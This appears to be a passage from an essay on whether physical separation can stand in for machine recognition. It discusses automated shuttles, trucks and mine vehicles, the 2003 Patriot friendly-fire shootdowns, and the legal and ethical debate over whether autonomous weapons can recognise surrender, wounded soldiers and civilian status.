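The only accident that Boersma and colleagues report was a collision between shuttles, with no outsiders involved and nobody on board. The control system divides the route into sections and gives a shuttle permission to enter the next one when it is free. On 6 December 2005, a shuttle lost contact with this system and stopped on the overpass, which has only one lane. The operator released the section by hand so that another vehicle could use it, but did so twice, and shuttles entered from both ends. The curve of the bridge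 did not match its specification, and the shuttles met at a point where their sensors could not detect the other vehicle in time to stop.

The service did not resume until autumn 2008, after changes to the software, communications network and operators' training. 2getthere's *Rivium* nevertheless advertises more than 25 years of "continuous daily service".

By 2018 there had been no other accidents. The six shuttles had each driven more than 200,000 kilometres, or at least 1.2 million in total, according to Intelligent Transport's *Plans to expand driverless Parkshuttle in the Netherlands revealed*. Waymo uses a rate of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in American cities. At that rate, one would expect 2.8 injury crashes over the shuttles' total distance, with about a 6% chance of none. The comparison is rough, because a slow shuttle in a Dutch business park has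 an easier task than a car in San Francisco. The record is encouraging but far too short to show how much safety the separation adds.

The separation does allow a very simple rule to work: the shuttle stops whenever it detects anything within a certain distance. *How safe are self-driving shuttles/people movers?*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, describes shuttles on trial in ordinary traffic that follow the same rule. They average less than 21 km/h, and other road users may overtake them dangerously. On the Rivium track, stopping for a person holds up the next shuttle but does not tempt a driver to pull out into oncoming traffic.

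### A priority lane on the Shin-Tomei Expressway

In March 2023, Japan's economy ministry set out plans to dedicate a lane of the Shin-Tomei Expressway to self-driving trucks at night (Jen, 2024, *Dedicated self driving truck lane to open in Japan*). The lane that opened on 3 March 2025 was only a priority lane, which ordinary vehicles may still use, although the government asks their drivers not to obstruct the test vehicles. It runs for about 100 kilometres and takes one of the three lanes in each direction, from 10 p.m. on weekdays until 5 a.m. (The Japan Times, 2025). Electronic signs announce the trial and the trucks carry special markings, according to the transport ministry's notice to drivers, *新東名高速道路における自動運転トラックの実証実験を開始* (MLIT, 2025).

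The lane made no marked difference to the surrounding traffic. In October 2024, before the trial, 43% to 54% of heavy vehicles used the left lane, depending on the hour. A year later, with the priority rule in force, 45% to 54% did. *自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について* (2026), MLIT's report on the results, gives these figures and attributes the lack of change partly to the small number of automated trucks on the road. In one case, a vehicle travelling at less than 70 km/h stayed in front of an automated truck for more than a minute, although the truck was driving at 80 km/h.

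The lane also does little to keep out pedestrians and cyclists, because the Shin-Tomei expressway already excluded them. Its ban on walking and its roadside barriers were in place long before the trial.

The entrances caused more difficulty. A truck accelerates slowly, and at the start of a slip road its sensors cannot detect the vehicles it will have to merge with. Roadside sensors therefore sent trucks the speed and position of the approaching traffic. Without this help, a following vehicle had to change lanes to avoid the truck in 4 of 48 merges (8.3%). No following vehicle had to change lanes in the 20 merges where a truck used the information to time its acceleration. This evidence is promising but weak, because even if the information made no difference, a set of 20 merges would include no such lane changes about 18% of the time.

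The roadside sensors could not create gaps in traffic. In 9% of the 74 merges that used them, the gap was too small to be safe, and the truck had to determine on its own whether to merge. The acceleration lane was also about 500 metres long, but MLIT plans its next trial on the Tohoku Expressway, where the trucks will have about 200 metres.

The ministry found no major problem with the driving system in complete runs between service areas. But the trucks met vehicles parked on an acceleration lane, a driver who cut in and risked contact, and a parked vehicle sticking out into the road after an exit. People in the cab sometimes had to take over. The published results don't include the total distance driven, so no accident rate can be calculated from them.

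The trucks also received warnings of hazards further ahead. Warnings of roadworks could include which lanes were closed, but those for broken-down vehicles and fallen objects gave a position without a lane. A truck would therefore be warned that a car had stopped ahead, but would have to use its own sensors to detect whether the car, or someone changing a tyre beside it, was in its path.

### Haul trucks in mines

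An open-pit mine is private land, so the company can decide who drives or walks on the roads that its autonomous haul trucks use. But it still has to send people in, for example to repair a truck or resurface a road.

Calvert and colleagues briefly summarise what automated transport in mines and automated buses have in common. Sensors fail to identify some objects, the vehicles need isolation from other traffic, and people in a control centre have to handle unplanned events. Operators also struggle to coordinate software updates between the vehicles and the surrounding infrastructure. The summary gives no fleet sizes or accident counts, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

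Map updates are a particular problem in a mine, where digging changes the roads. Suppose the trucks receive a new map overnight, but the screen in a maintenance worker's pickup still shows the old one. The worker may wait in a place that the old map marks as unused but that is now directly on a truck's route. Both vehicles have permission to be there, so the truck has to detect the pickup. The company could avoid this by keeping the trucks parked until every vehicle on the site has confirmed that it has the new map.

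### Barriers, paint and permission

These arrangements differ in how easily someone can enter and in what they leave for the vehicle to do.

| Separation | What a person has to do to get in | What the vehicle still has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and platform doors | Force a door or climb a wall | Blocked doors and trains ahead |
| Low fence and crossing barriers | Step over the fence or walk round a barrier | Anyone on the track, mostly by stopping |
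| Priority lane | Change lanes | Nearly everything a truck meets on a motorway |
| Permission to enter a site | Obtain permission or ignore the rule | Staff, their vehicles and mistakes in the schedule |

A wall keeps out even people who do not know the rule behind it, such as toddlers and drunk pedestrians. Drivers stay out of a painted lane only if they notice the markings, understand them and are willing to cooperate. Requiring permission to enter works well with trained staff, but someone must keep an accurate record of who is inside.

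Physical barriers also make failures easier to detect. A platform door can have a switch that holds the train while the door is open. Nothing opens or breaks when a car crosses a painted line, so detecting the car would require cameras that could tell it from an automated truck, which is a recognition task again.

Barriers are least useful where people have to cross. Rivium has a crossing every 225 metres on average, and each one depends on a barrier working and on people waiting behind it. A city street with shops on both sides would need many more crossings, or people would have to take long detours on foot.

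### What separation costs

The municipality paid 2.84 million euros for the first Rivium system. It contributed 5 million euros to the second, the transport company contributed 1.8 million, and an undisclosed amount came from European funding. The disclosed sums for the second system come to about 3.8 million euros per kilometre, including vehicles, even though part of the track already existed. Staff remain the largest running cost, because operators still have to watch the shuttles, keep them clean and help passengers.

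A reserved motorway lane costs less to build but takes space from other traffic. On the Shin-Tomei, a strictly reserved lane would take up a third of the road, and on a motorway with two lanes each way it would take up half. A member of the ministry's expert panel therefore advised that any trial on such roads start with lightly used stretches (MLIT, *自動運転の実現に向けたインフラ連携の取組について*).

Separation also limits where the vehicles are useful. In 2018, cities with automated metros had an average of about 24 kilometres of automated line, so most journeys still depended on other transport. Logistics Manager's *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan* describes a partly automated semi-trailer that travelled about 500 kilometres between Tokyo and Osaka but used its automation for only about 100 kilometres. A company would still need a driver for the rest, or a place to change over at each end.

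Japan is considering a fully enclosed freight network, the Autoflow Road, in which automated carts would run underground or along the median or shoulder of motorways. ARC Watching's *自動物流道路の社会実装への道筋* (2025) cites an estimate that it could carry 8% to 22% of the 940 million tonnes of freight that Japan expects to lack drivers for in fiscal 2030, which would leave at least 78% to ordinary roads.

Separating the vehicles also restricts people who never use them. The cyclists on the Rivium overpass used it because it was a good route. If a city fenced off lanes for driverless cars, someone who now crosses the street to a chemist's might have to walk to the next crossing and back. A person with a walking frame could end up staying at home instead. Cameras and laser scanners that reliably recognised her would be a better solution, because she could still cross where she does now.

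Repair and rescue crews have to go inside, and the third premise is false while they are there. In an emergency exercise during the Shin-Tomei trial, the operators gave the road authority the truck's location, pictures of the scene and details of the load. The participants identified the minimum information that crews need but had not yet settled who would do what. According to MLIT's *令和７年度実証実験の結果について*, the ministry has not yet worked out how to maintain and repair the Autoflow Road, which is designed to have nobody in it.

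The usual answer is to stop every vehicle in the section until the crew has left. The vehicles then don't have to recognize anything, but somebody has to release the section correctly, and the operator at Rivium made a mistake in doing this. Keeping people out also means that nobody is nearby when something goes wrong. Wróbel and others, cited by Calvert and colleagues, reviewed 100 shipping accidents and judged that ships without crews would run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would have worse consequences.

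### Pressure to leave the track

A successful separated system creates demand for service to places it cannot reach. According to CIVITAS's *Introducing automated people movers*, the first Rivium line was slow, made passengers wait because it had a single track, and soon had too little capacity for the growing business park. The second line was longer, and the planned third generation of shuttles would go about 300 metres further, on public roads, to a passenger ferry stop. 2getthere expected this extension to bring 20% more passengers. An alderman hoped to extend the line to Erasmus University and also anticipated a new football stadium, according to ITS International's *2getthere expands driverless system to run on Rotterdam’s public roads*.

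The surroundings were also changing, as developers converted offices and added shops and housing that would turn the business park into a mixed neighbourhood (MaaS Alliance, 2020). Office workers on their way to the metro are fairly predictable, but housing brings children, who may climb a low fence. A track can therefore become more open even if its fence stays the same.

None of this makes the extension a mistake. The planners arranged for an independent safety assessor and involved the Dutch vehicle authority. The operator's account, Transdev's *ParkShuttle Rivium*, reports that the six new shuttles passed their factory tests and went through road trials. But the old shuttles' record on the track is weak evidence of how the new ones will behave among cars, because the track excluded most of the difficult cases.

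### Roads have always been shaped to vehicles

Defenders of separate lanes can reply that none of these drawbacks is new. Railways have fences, motorways exclude cyclists, and pavements keep pedestrians away from cars. On this view, it is arbitrary to accept a road designed around human drivers and object to one designed around software. In *Automated Vehicles*, a shorter version of their chapter, Calvert, Johnsen and George treat road design as one of the ordinary ways for people's reasons to shape how vehicles behave.

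The changes can also be small. In Kashiwa, near Tokyo, engineers moved a stop line back six metres at a junction used by an automated bus and narrowed a hatched area in the road. Together with new road markings on the route, this cut the number of times a person had to take over there from 0.22 to 0.11 per trip. After they removed the hatched area, the figure fell to 0.06. Nobody lost access to the street, and the ministry found that the changes made it safer for ordinary drivers too.

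The reply is a good answer to anybody who thinks adapting a road to a machine is wrong in principle, but it is a weaker defence of closing existing streets. Unlike a new motorway, a fenced lane on a shopping street takes away a road that pedestrians already use. Past changes also left some people worse off, and people getting used to laws against jaywalking does not show that those laws were fair.

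Motorways have fences to keep pedestrians away from fast traffic, but drivers can still recognise a man waving from the hard shoulder and slow down. The vehicle that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine lacks this ability and relies on the fence instead, so a hole in its fence is much more serious than one beside a motorway.

### When separation can replace recognition

Separation can remove most of the need for recognition where people can enter only at a few controlled points and stopping is a safe response to anyone who gets in. Metros with platform doors meet both conditions, and Rivium comes fairly close. A shuttle there has to detect a person on the track, but it can stop without knowing whether the person is skating, lost or hurt. It may still need a human operator to find out which before it moves again.

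Speed makes the second condition harder to meet. At the same deceleration, a truck at 80 km/h needs more than six times the braking distance of a shuttle at 32 km/h. A truck that stops in a motorway lane may also cause a crash behind it. A truck on the Shin-Tomei therefore has to predict whether a slow vehicle will move over or a merging driver will give way, although a separate lane was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

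Elsewhere, other equipment or people do the recognition instead of the vehicle. Japan has tested roadside sensors that tell automated buses whether it is safe to turn right across oncoming traffic. At signal-controlled junctions in five cities, people had to take over in 63 of 435 trips without the sensors (14.5%) and in 22 of 558 trips with them (3.9%). The sensors improve on the bus's own view because they can see past a large lorry that blocks it.

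But the sensors can fail. In Shimotsuke, a camera's mounting sank a few millimetres, and some of the objects the camera was meant to detect no longer fitted in the picture. In Shijonawate, a fault in the program for a roadside lidar caused the system to signal that a bus could enter a junction when it should have stopped for oncoming traffic. This happened several times, and the repair took about 19 days. The person on board prevented the bus from acting on the error, but a driverless bus that relied on the lidar to cover its blind spots would have had nobody to correct it.

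## Patriot missile batteries and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles, relies on signals from aircraft and information from other units to recognise friendly planes, much as Japan's automated buses relied on roadside sensors for what they could not detect themselves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

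Patriot's job in 2003 was to protect designated areas from tactical ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. A battery could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US units fired on 11 targets in all, and the other two (18%) were the friendly aircraft.

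### How Patriot sorts what its radar detects

Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies it as an aircraft, an anti-radiation missile or a ballistic missile. The computer uses the object's speed, trajectory and altitude, along with any identification signal, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. These measurements work at night and at long range, but because they describe how an object moves, an aircraft can briefly fit the definition of a missile.

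In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground unit sends a request by radio, and equipment on the aircraft automatically replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft's equipment may have failed or the ground unit may not have the right codes. In earlier exercises, too many requests at once had also overloaded the equipment, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

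Armies also identify aircraft by where they fly. A Patriot battery commander told FlightGlobal that an aircraft in a safe corridor counts as unknown if its IFF (identification friend or foe) fails, and that his crew may not shoot at it. The crew of a radar plane or the air operations centre should then identify it.

### What automatic mode left to the crew

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, the crew can still abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the laboratory study of the crews' performance after the losses, had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. He therefore has some stake in showing that the losses were predictable, but the Defense Science Board also found Patriot's operation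 "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the war.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would fly that high, and hesitation could let a missile destroy a city. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic. When it entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode, but they switched it on against Iraqi missiles in 1991 because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly.

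In automatic mode, the crew watched for errors and had few chances to influence the computer's decision. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Uber's operator in Tempe had much the same task.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. Early on 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair in a larger group of coalition aircraft. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

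As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight towards the crew. They were watching for ballistic missiles, but their rules allowed them to defend themselves. The battery sent an IFF request and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres), killing both men aboard instantly.

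The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed them.

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. The battery could not check Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes, which the inquiry lists as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 request either.

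Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In terms of Nozick's two conditionals, broad criteria make the system more likely to register a missile when there is one, but also more likely to register one when there is none.

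The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training had not concentrated on false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer was choosing targets. The Army briefing's advice to avoid "autonomous fire units" may use the word in the same sense, although Government Executive interprets it as advice against automatic mode.

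According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, such as the first appearance of the track and the last chance to fire, but neither source explains the difference. In a minute, the crew could have asked another unit about the track if they had a working link, whereas 10 seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the computer's classification. The inquiry judged that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but a delay would also have let a real anti-radiation missile get closer.

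The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot: its missile criteria, rules for firing, training, isolated operation and IFF procedures. Both accounts can be true, but the American one does not explain why a descending aircraft matched the criteria for a missile so easily.

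Press reports at the time suggested that the Tornado had missed the safe zone for returning aircraft. The British inquiry found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. It suggested that the aircraft might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which areas their missiles covered.

### What the air picture would have added

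The battery detected the Tornado and measured its movement accurately, but it lacked the surrounding context: a group of coalition aircraft was returning, and this one was descending towards its own base. A longer record of its flight might also have shown it travelling out of Iraq in a way that no missile aimed at the battery would.

Any of these facts would have made an attack a less likely explanation. None was apparent from the descent alone, just as Uber's software could infer little from a few moments of Elaine Herzberg's movement after it had discarded her earlier positions. The inquiry concludes that a better picture of the airspace would probably have made the crew more able to recognise a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF. They could have done so by noticing that a returning aircraft was due in that part of the sky, even without identifying it as a Tornado.

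### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. A second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. White died six seconds after radioing that he had seen two launches, according to his father (UPI, 2003).

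Hawley's 2017 account differs. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. When a missile track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired because the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. He says there was no ballistic missile, and that the Patriot missile's seeker found White's aircraft while searching for one.

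According to Central Command, the batteries misidentified a real aircraft, whereas Hawley says they tracked something that did not exist and the aircraft happened to be nearby. Central Command also said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the shot. The Army may not have followed the recommendation. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command also found violations of the procedures for obtaining launch status, which fits Hawley's account of a misunderstood order.

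On either account, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars of the same type, using similar software in the same area, can make the same error for the same reason.

### Rare missiles in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights, yet these made up 18% of its 11 targets. With the same nine missiles, keeping that share below 1% would have required Patriot to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 flights or so.

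In a hypothetical attack in which Iraq fired 900 missiles and Patriot engaged them all, the two friendly aircraft would have been only about 0.2% of its targets. A design that makes a tolerable share of mistakes under mass attack can therefore be unacceptable when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Patriot was limited to missile defence, but friendly aircraft still flew through its radar coverage.

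### A limited machine or a failure to inform it

One reading of these losses is that Patriot could not account for context. Hawley calls its classification "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and operational tests before the war had already shown that it sometimes misclassified objects. A descending Tornado fitted the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, and the crew could not have changed that by being more careful.

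The other reading is that the Army and its allies failed to supply context that they had. Somebody in the coalition knew that the Tornado was returning, but the battery lacked the equipment to share the air picture. The problems with IFF were also already known. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that tests had found communication problems in identifying aircraft as early as the 1990s. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had permanently fixed such a familiar weakness. According to the Army briefing, training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, so officers had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

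The second reading explains the loss of the Tornado better. Working IFF, narrower criteria for identifying Iraqi missiles or a link to headquarters might each have prevented it, and none of these required a machine that understood why aircraft return to base. But the F/A-18 case shows that a link alone is not enough, because two batteries and a command centre were in contact and shared the same mistake. Correcting it required information from outside the Patriot units, which the organisation could supply, and a clear way to stop a launch, which automatic mode made difficult.

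People also misidentified targets. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was enemy air defence, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. This is an imperfect comparison with the Patriot's own errors, because Government Executive reports that the battery, which its crew had left on automatic while they took cover, had first identified his aircraft as hostile.

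### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry's reviewing officer recommended an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Royal Air Force was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The check and the warning would help an aircrew discover a fault like the Tornado's, but would not stop a battery from misclassifying an aircraft.

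The US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but could leave too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, and luckily there were no more missiles to intercept. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held authority over Patriot launches.

The Army later added Weapon Safe, a feature that requires an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot fires. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes it as a replacement for keeping launchers on standby. If his account of the F/A-18 is right, Weapon Safe could have saved White, because the order to ready the launchers would not have fired them. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down chose to fire based on the information they had.

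The Army also taught crews to question the computer's classification and had them practise situations like those of 2003, but it did not greatly lengthen their training. In exercises to test revised software around 2006, crews still shot down friendly aircraft far too often, according to Hawley's 2007 report. A decade later he wrote that similar errors occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

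## Recognising surrender, wounds and civilian status on the battlefield

The Tornado carried equipment meant to identify it to its own side, but a soldier on foot who wants to surrender can usually signal only with his hands, his voice and perhaps a white cloth. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks whether an autonomous weapon could recognise that the soldier is surrendering. He assumes for the sake of argument that weapons can tell military from civilian objects in at least some settings, but weapons that did this well could still shoot people who had surrendered.

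Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat (out of the fight). A soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is hors de combat if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

### Surrender as a public signal

Sparrow breaks surrender down into three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to perceive this, and he intends his signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent. As with a promise, a soldier who gives the signal and means it has thereby surrendered, and from that moment he is no longer a lawful target.

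To recognise surrender, a weapon has to interpret posture and movement. Detecting a person with a rifle is easier than telling that he has dropped it, left cover and raised his hands. The signals also vary. A tank crew, for example, typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out. If two armies follow different conventions, an observer has to work out what the other side means. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is "fundamentally a question of recognizing an intention".

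Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disagrees in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He points out that the legal test is how a soldier acts, not what he thinks. The ICRC's commentary on Article 41 gives examples of surrender such as laying down arms and raising the hands, or coming out of a shelter with a white flag. A man who secretly wants to give up but stays in his trench with his rifle remains a lawful target. Heller therefore argues that a machine only has to recognise a limited number of behaviours.

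Since Sparrow also requires a public signal, the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can list the signals in advance. Events in Ukraine suggest that soldiers can improvise new ones. Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes Russian soldiers holding written messages up to drone cameras. A classifier trained on raised hands and white flags could easily miss a sheet of paper. But an army can also create a convention, as Ukraine did in 2022 with a video showing Russian soldiers how to surrender to its drones. Heller's approach works best for soldiers who know such a convention and can follow it, and a man with a broken arm may be able to raise only one hand.

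The evidence that weapons can already recognise surrender is thin. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, says that some can, citing two 2015 articles about claims made for South Korean sentry guns. Heller cites an earlier paper by Wood. Neither Wood nor Heller gives an error rate. Researchers could usefully test such weapons on footage of actors surrendering in smoke, with one arm in a sling or with a rifle held overhead, and on similar scenes in which nobody surrenders, counting both missed surrenders and false detections.

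### Feigned surrender

Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of perfidy, which means winning an enemy's trust in the protections of the law and then betraying it. If soldiers did this often, nobody would dare accept a surrender. Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon must therefore distinguish real surrenders from false ones. If it always held its fire when people raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. Even after soldiers had faked one surrender, attacking them when they raised their hands again would require great confidence that the second surrender was also false.

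If a weapon cannot take prisoners, a soldier may surrender to it sincerely and then wait in vain for someone to collect him. Sparrow thinks he would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies that knew this might suspect every surrender to a machine.

Heller replies that people are also bad at detecting perfidy. He argues that soldiers would have given it up long ago if it rarely worked, because it usually requires them to expose themselves, for example by putting down their weapons. Heller also reads the law as protecting a soldier who has clearly surrendered, even if the enemy suspects a trick, until he does something hostile such as reaching for his rifle. Sparrow allows an attack earlier, when it is reasonable to conclude that the surrender is false.

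Heller's rule would make the machine's task much easier, because it would only have to detect a hostile movement, not judge whether a surrender is sincere. A machine can also take the risk of waiting for that movement. Oleg Fedorishin, head of research and development at the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, said that if a surrendering soldier attacks a robot, the worst result is some destroyed metal. This approach deals with ambushes, but not with soldiers who keep their hands up only until the machine has gone.

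### How reliable a machine has to be

Suppose that soldiers in the field recognise 90% of surrenders, that soldiers who took every reasonable care would recognise 97%, and that a new weapon recognises 95% (these numbers are invented). Whether the weapon is reliable enough depends on which of three standards it must meet.

Sparrow's lowest standard is the performance of actual soldiers, and the hypothetical weapon exceeds it. He thinks consequentialists, who judge the rules of war by their results, should accept this standard. If the weapon replaced soldiers, it would attack five fewer of every hundred people who tried to surrender.

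A more demanding standard requires autonomous weapons to perform as well as soldiers who do everything that can reasonably be expected of them. Sparrow associates this standard with Kantian and other deontological theories, which hold that people are owed certain treatment whatever the overall results. Some soldiers check for surrender carelessly or not at all. A weapon that only outperforms those soldiers does not meet the standard, because an army owes a surrendering enemy at least as much care when it sends a machine as when it sends a soldier.

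The highest of the three standards Sparrow considers is near perfection, rather than perfection, because no amount of testing can prove that a system will never fail. A person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all, and a soldier who attacks him by honest mistake is excused but has still violated an obligation. Sparrow adds that machine performance has no obvious upper limit, so human limits need not set the standard for machines. He considers near perfection more contentious than the other two standards and does not choose among the three.

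All three standards concern missed surrenders, so a weapon that never fired would meet them. An army therefore also has to decide how often the weapon may spare someone who is still fighting. The consequentialist case also depends on what the weapon replaces. If the army would not otherwise have attacked, the deaths from the 5% of surrenders the weapon misses are additional.

### Permission, restricted targets and beacons

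One remedy is to require a person's approval before the weapon attacks. Requiring approval only in uncertain cases is not enough, because a weapon that fails to detect a surrender may also fail to flag the case as uncertain. Requiring it for every attack would catch more errors, but this needs a working radio link and enough time for a person to check the target. Sparrow notes that armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can fight without such a link and faster than people can decide. A weapon that always needed approval would no longer be autonomous under the usual definition.

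Designers could instead restrict what the weapon attacks or what it fires, an approach that John Canning promoted in the early American debate. Sparrow considers several versions:

- If the weapon attacks only unmanned machines, it cannot kill anyone who is surrendering. It would have little military use, however, and it would have to tell a robotic tank from one with a crew.
- If it attacks only people who are firing, its targets have clearly not surrendered. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which is lawful. This would still be useful to the other side, but the weapon could not attack troops moving into position.
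- If it aims at equipment or uses munitions meant not to kill, fewer people will die. But a shot at a tank's gun can kill the crew, and a rubber bullet can kill someone it hits in the temple. People who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with these weapons either.

Limiting the weapon to targeting people who are firing seems the most promising of these, because gunfire is easier to detect than an intention to surrender. This makes the weapon less useful but its task much simpler.

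Sparrow also considers surrender beacons, devices that would send an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry them, but it is hard to imagine every infantryman having one, let alone every member of an irregular militia. Machines would also still have to read gestures unless armies stopped recognising every other form of surrender. Under that rule, a soldier who had lost his beacon would remain a target even if he stood in the open with his hands up. The Tornado's crew died in a similar way, after their aircraft failed to send a reply that would have protected them. Sparrow leaves open whether such a rule would be acceptable, and is more hopeful about confining the weapons to settings such as submarine warfare.

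### The wounded

Unlike a surrendering soldier, who can make his signal clearer, a soldier who has fainted from blood loss cannot signal at all. Article 41 protects anyone who is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. Injury alone does not qualify, so, as Wood points out, a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. According to a law textbook that Heller quotes, a sleeping soldier is also a lawful target. From above, a sleeping soldier and an unconscious one may look exactly alike.

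An attacker's legal duties depend partly on what he can know. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, under a rule from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at each person, with a pilot strafing it, who can do neither. The infantryman has to spare some wounded men whom the pilot could not be expected to notice.

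Applied to machines, this seems to reward an army for buying weapons with poor sensors. Wood replies that a weapon's limits restrict where a commander may use it and do not excuse him if he ignores them. For example, a weapon that cannot recognise wounded people might be acceptable for a single strike, because it could not attack again the people it had just wounded, though it could still hit someone who was already lying wounded when it arrived.

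Lawyers also disagree about soldiers who are helpless but unhurt. Under the ICRC's commentary, a defenceless enemy is hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood rejects this because an unarmed man can still be dangerous and only he can decide to stop fighting. If an armed drone hovers over a lone soldier with an empty rifle, he may already be protected under the commentary's rule, but under Wood's he must first surrender. A machine following Wood's rule could wait for a gesture of surrender, while one following the commentary's would have to judge how helpless he was.

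### Civilians who may be taking part in the fighting

Civilians can be attacked only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance of 2009, on which Heller relies, has three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and objects.
- **Direct causation:** that harm would follow directly from the act or from a military operation of which it forms part.
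- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict against another.

Shooting at soldiers and carrying ammunition to the front line both pass all three tests. The third test concerns the objective purpose of the act, so someone who carries the ammunition reluctantly is still taking part. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

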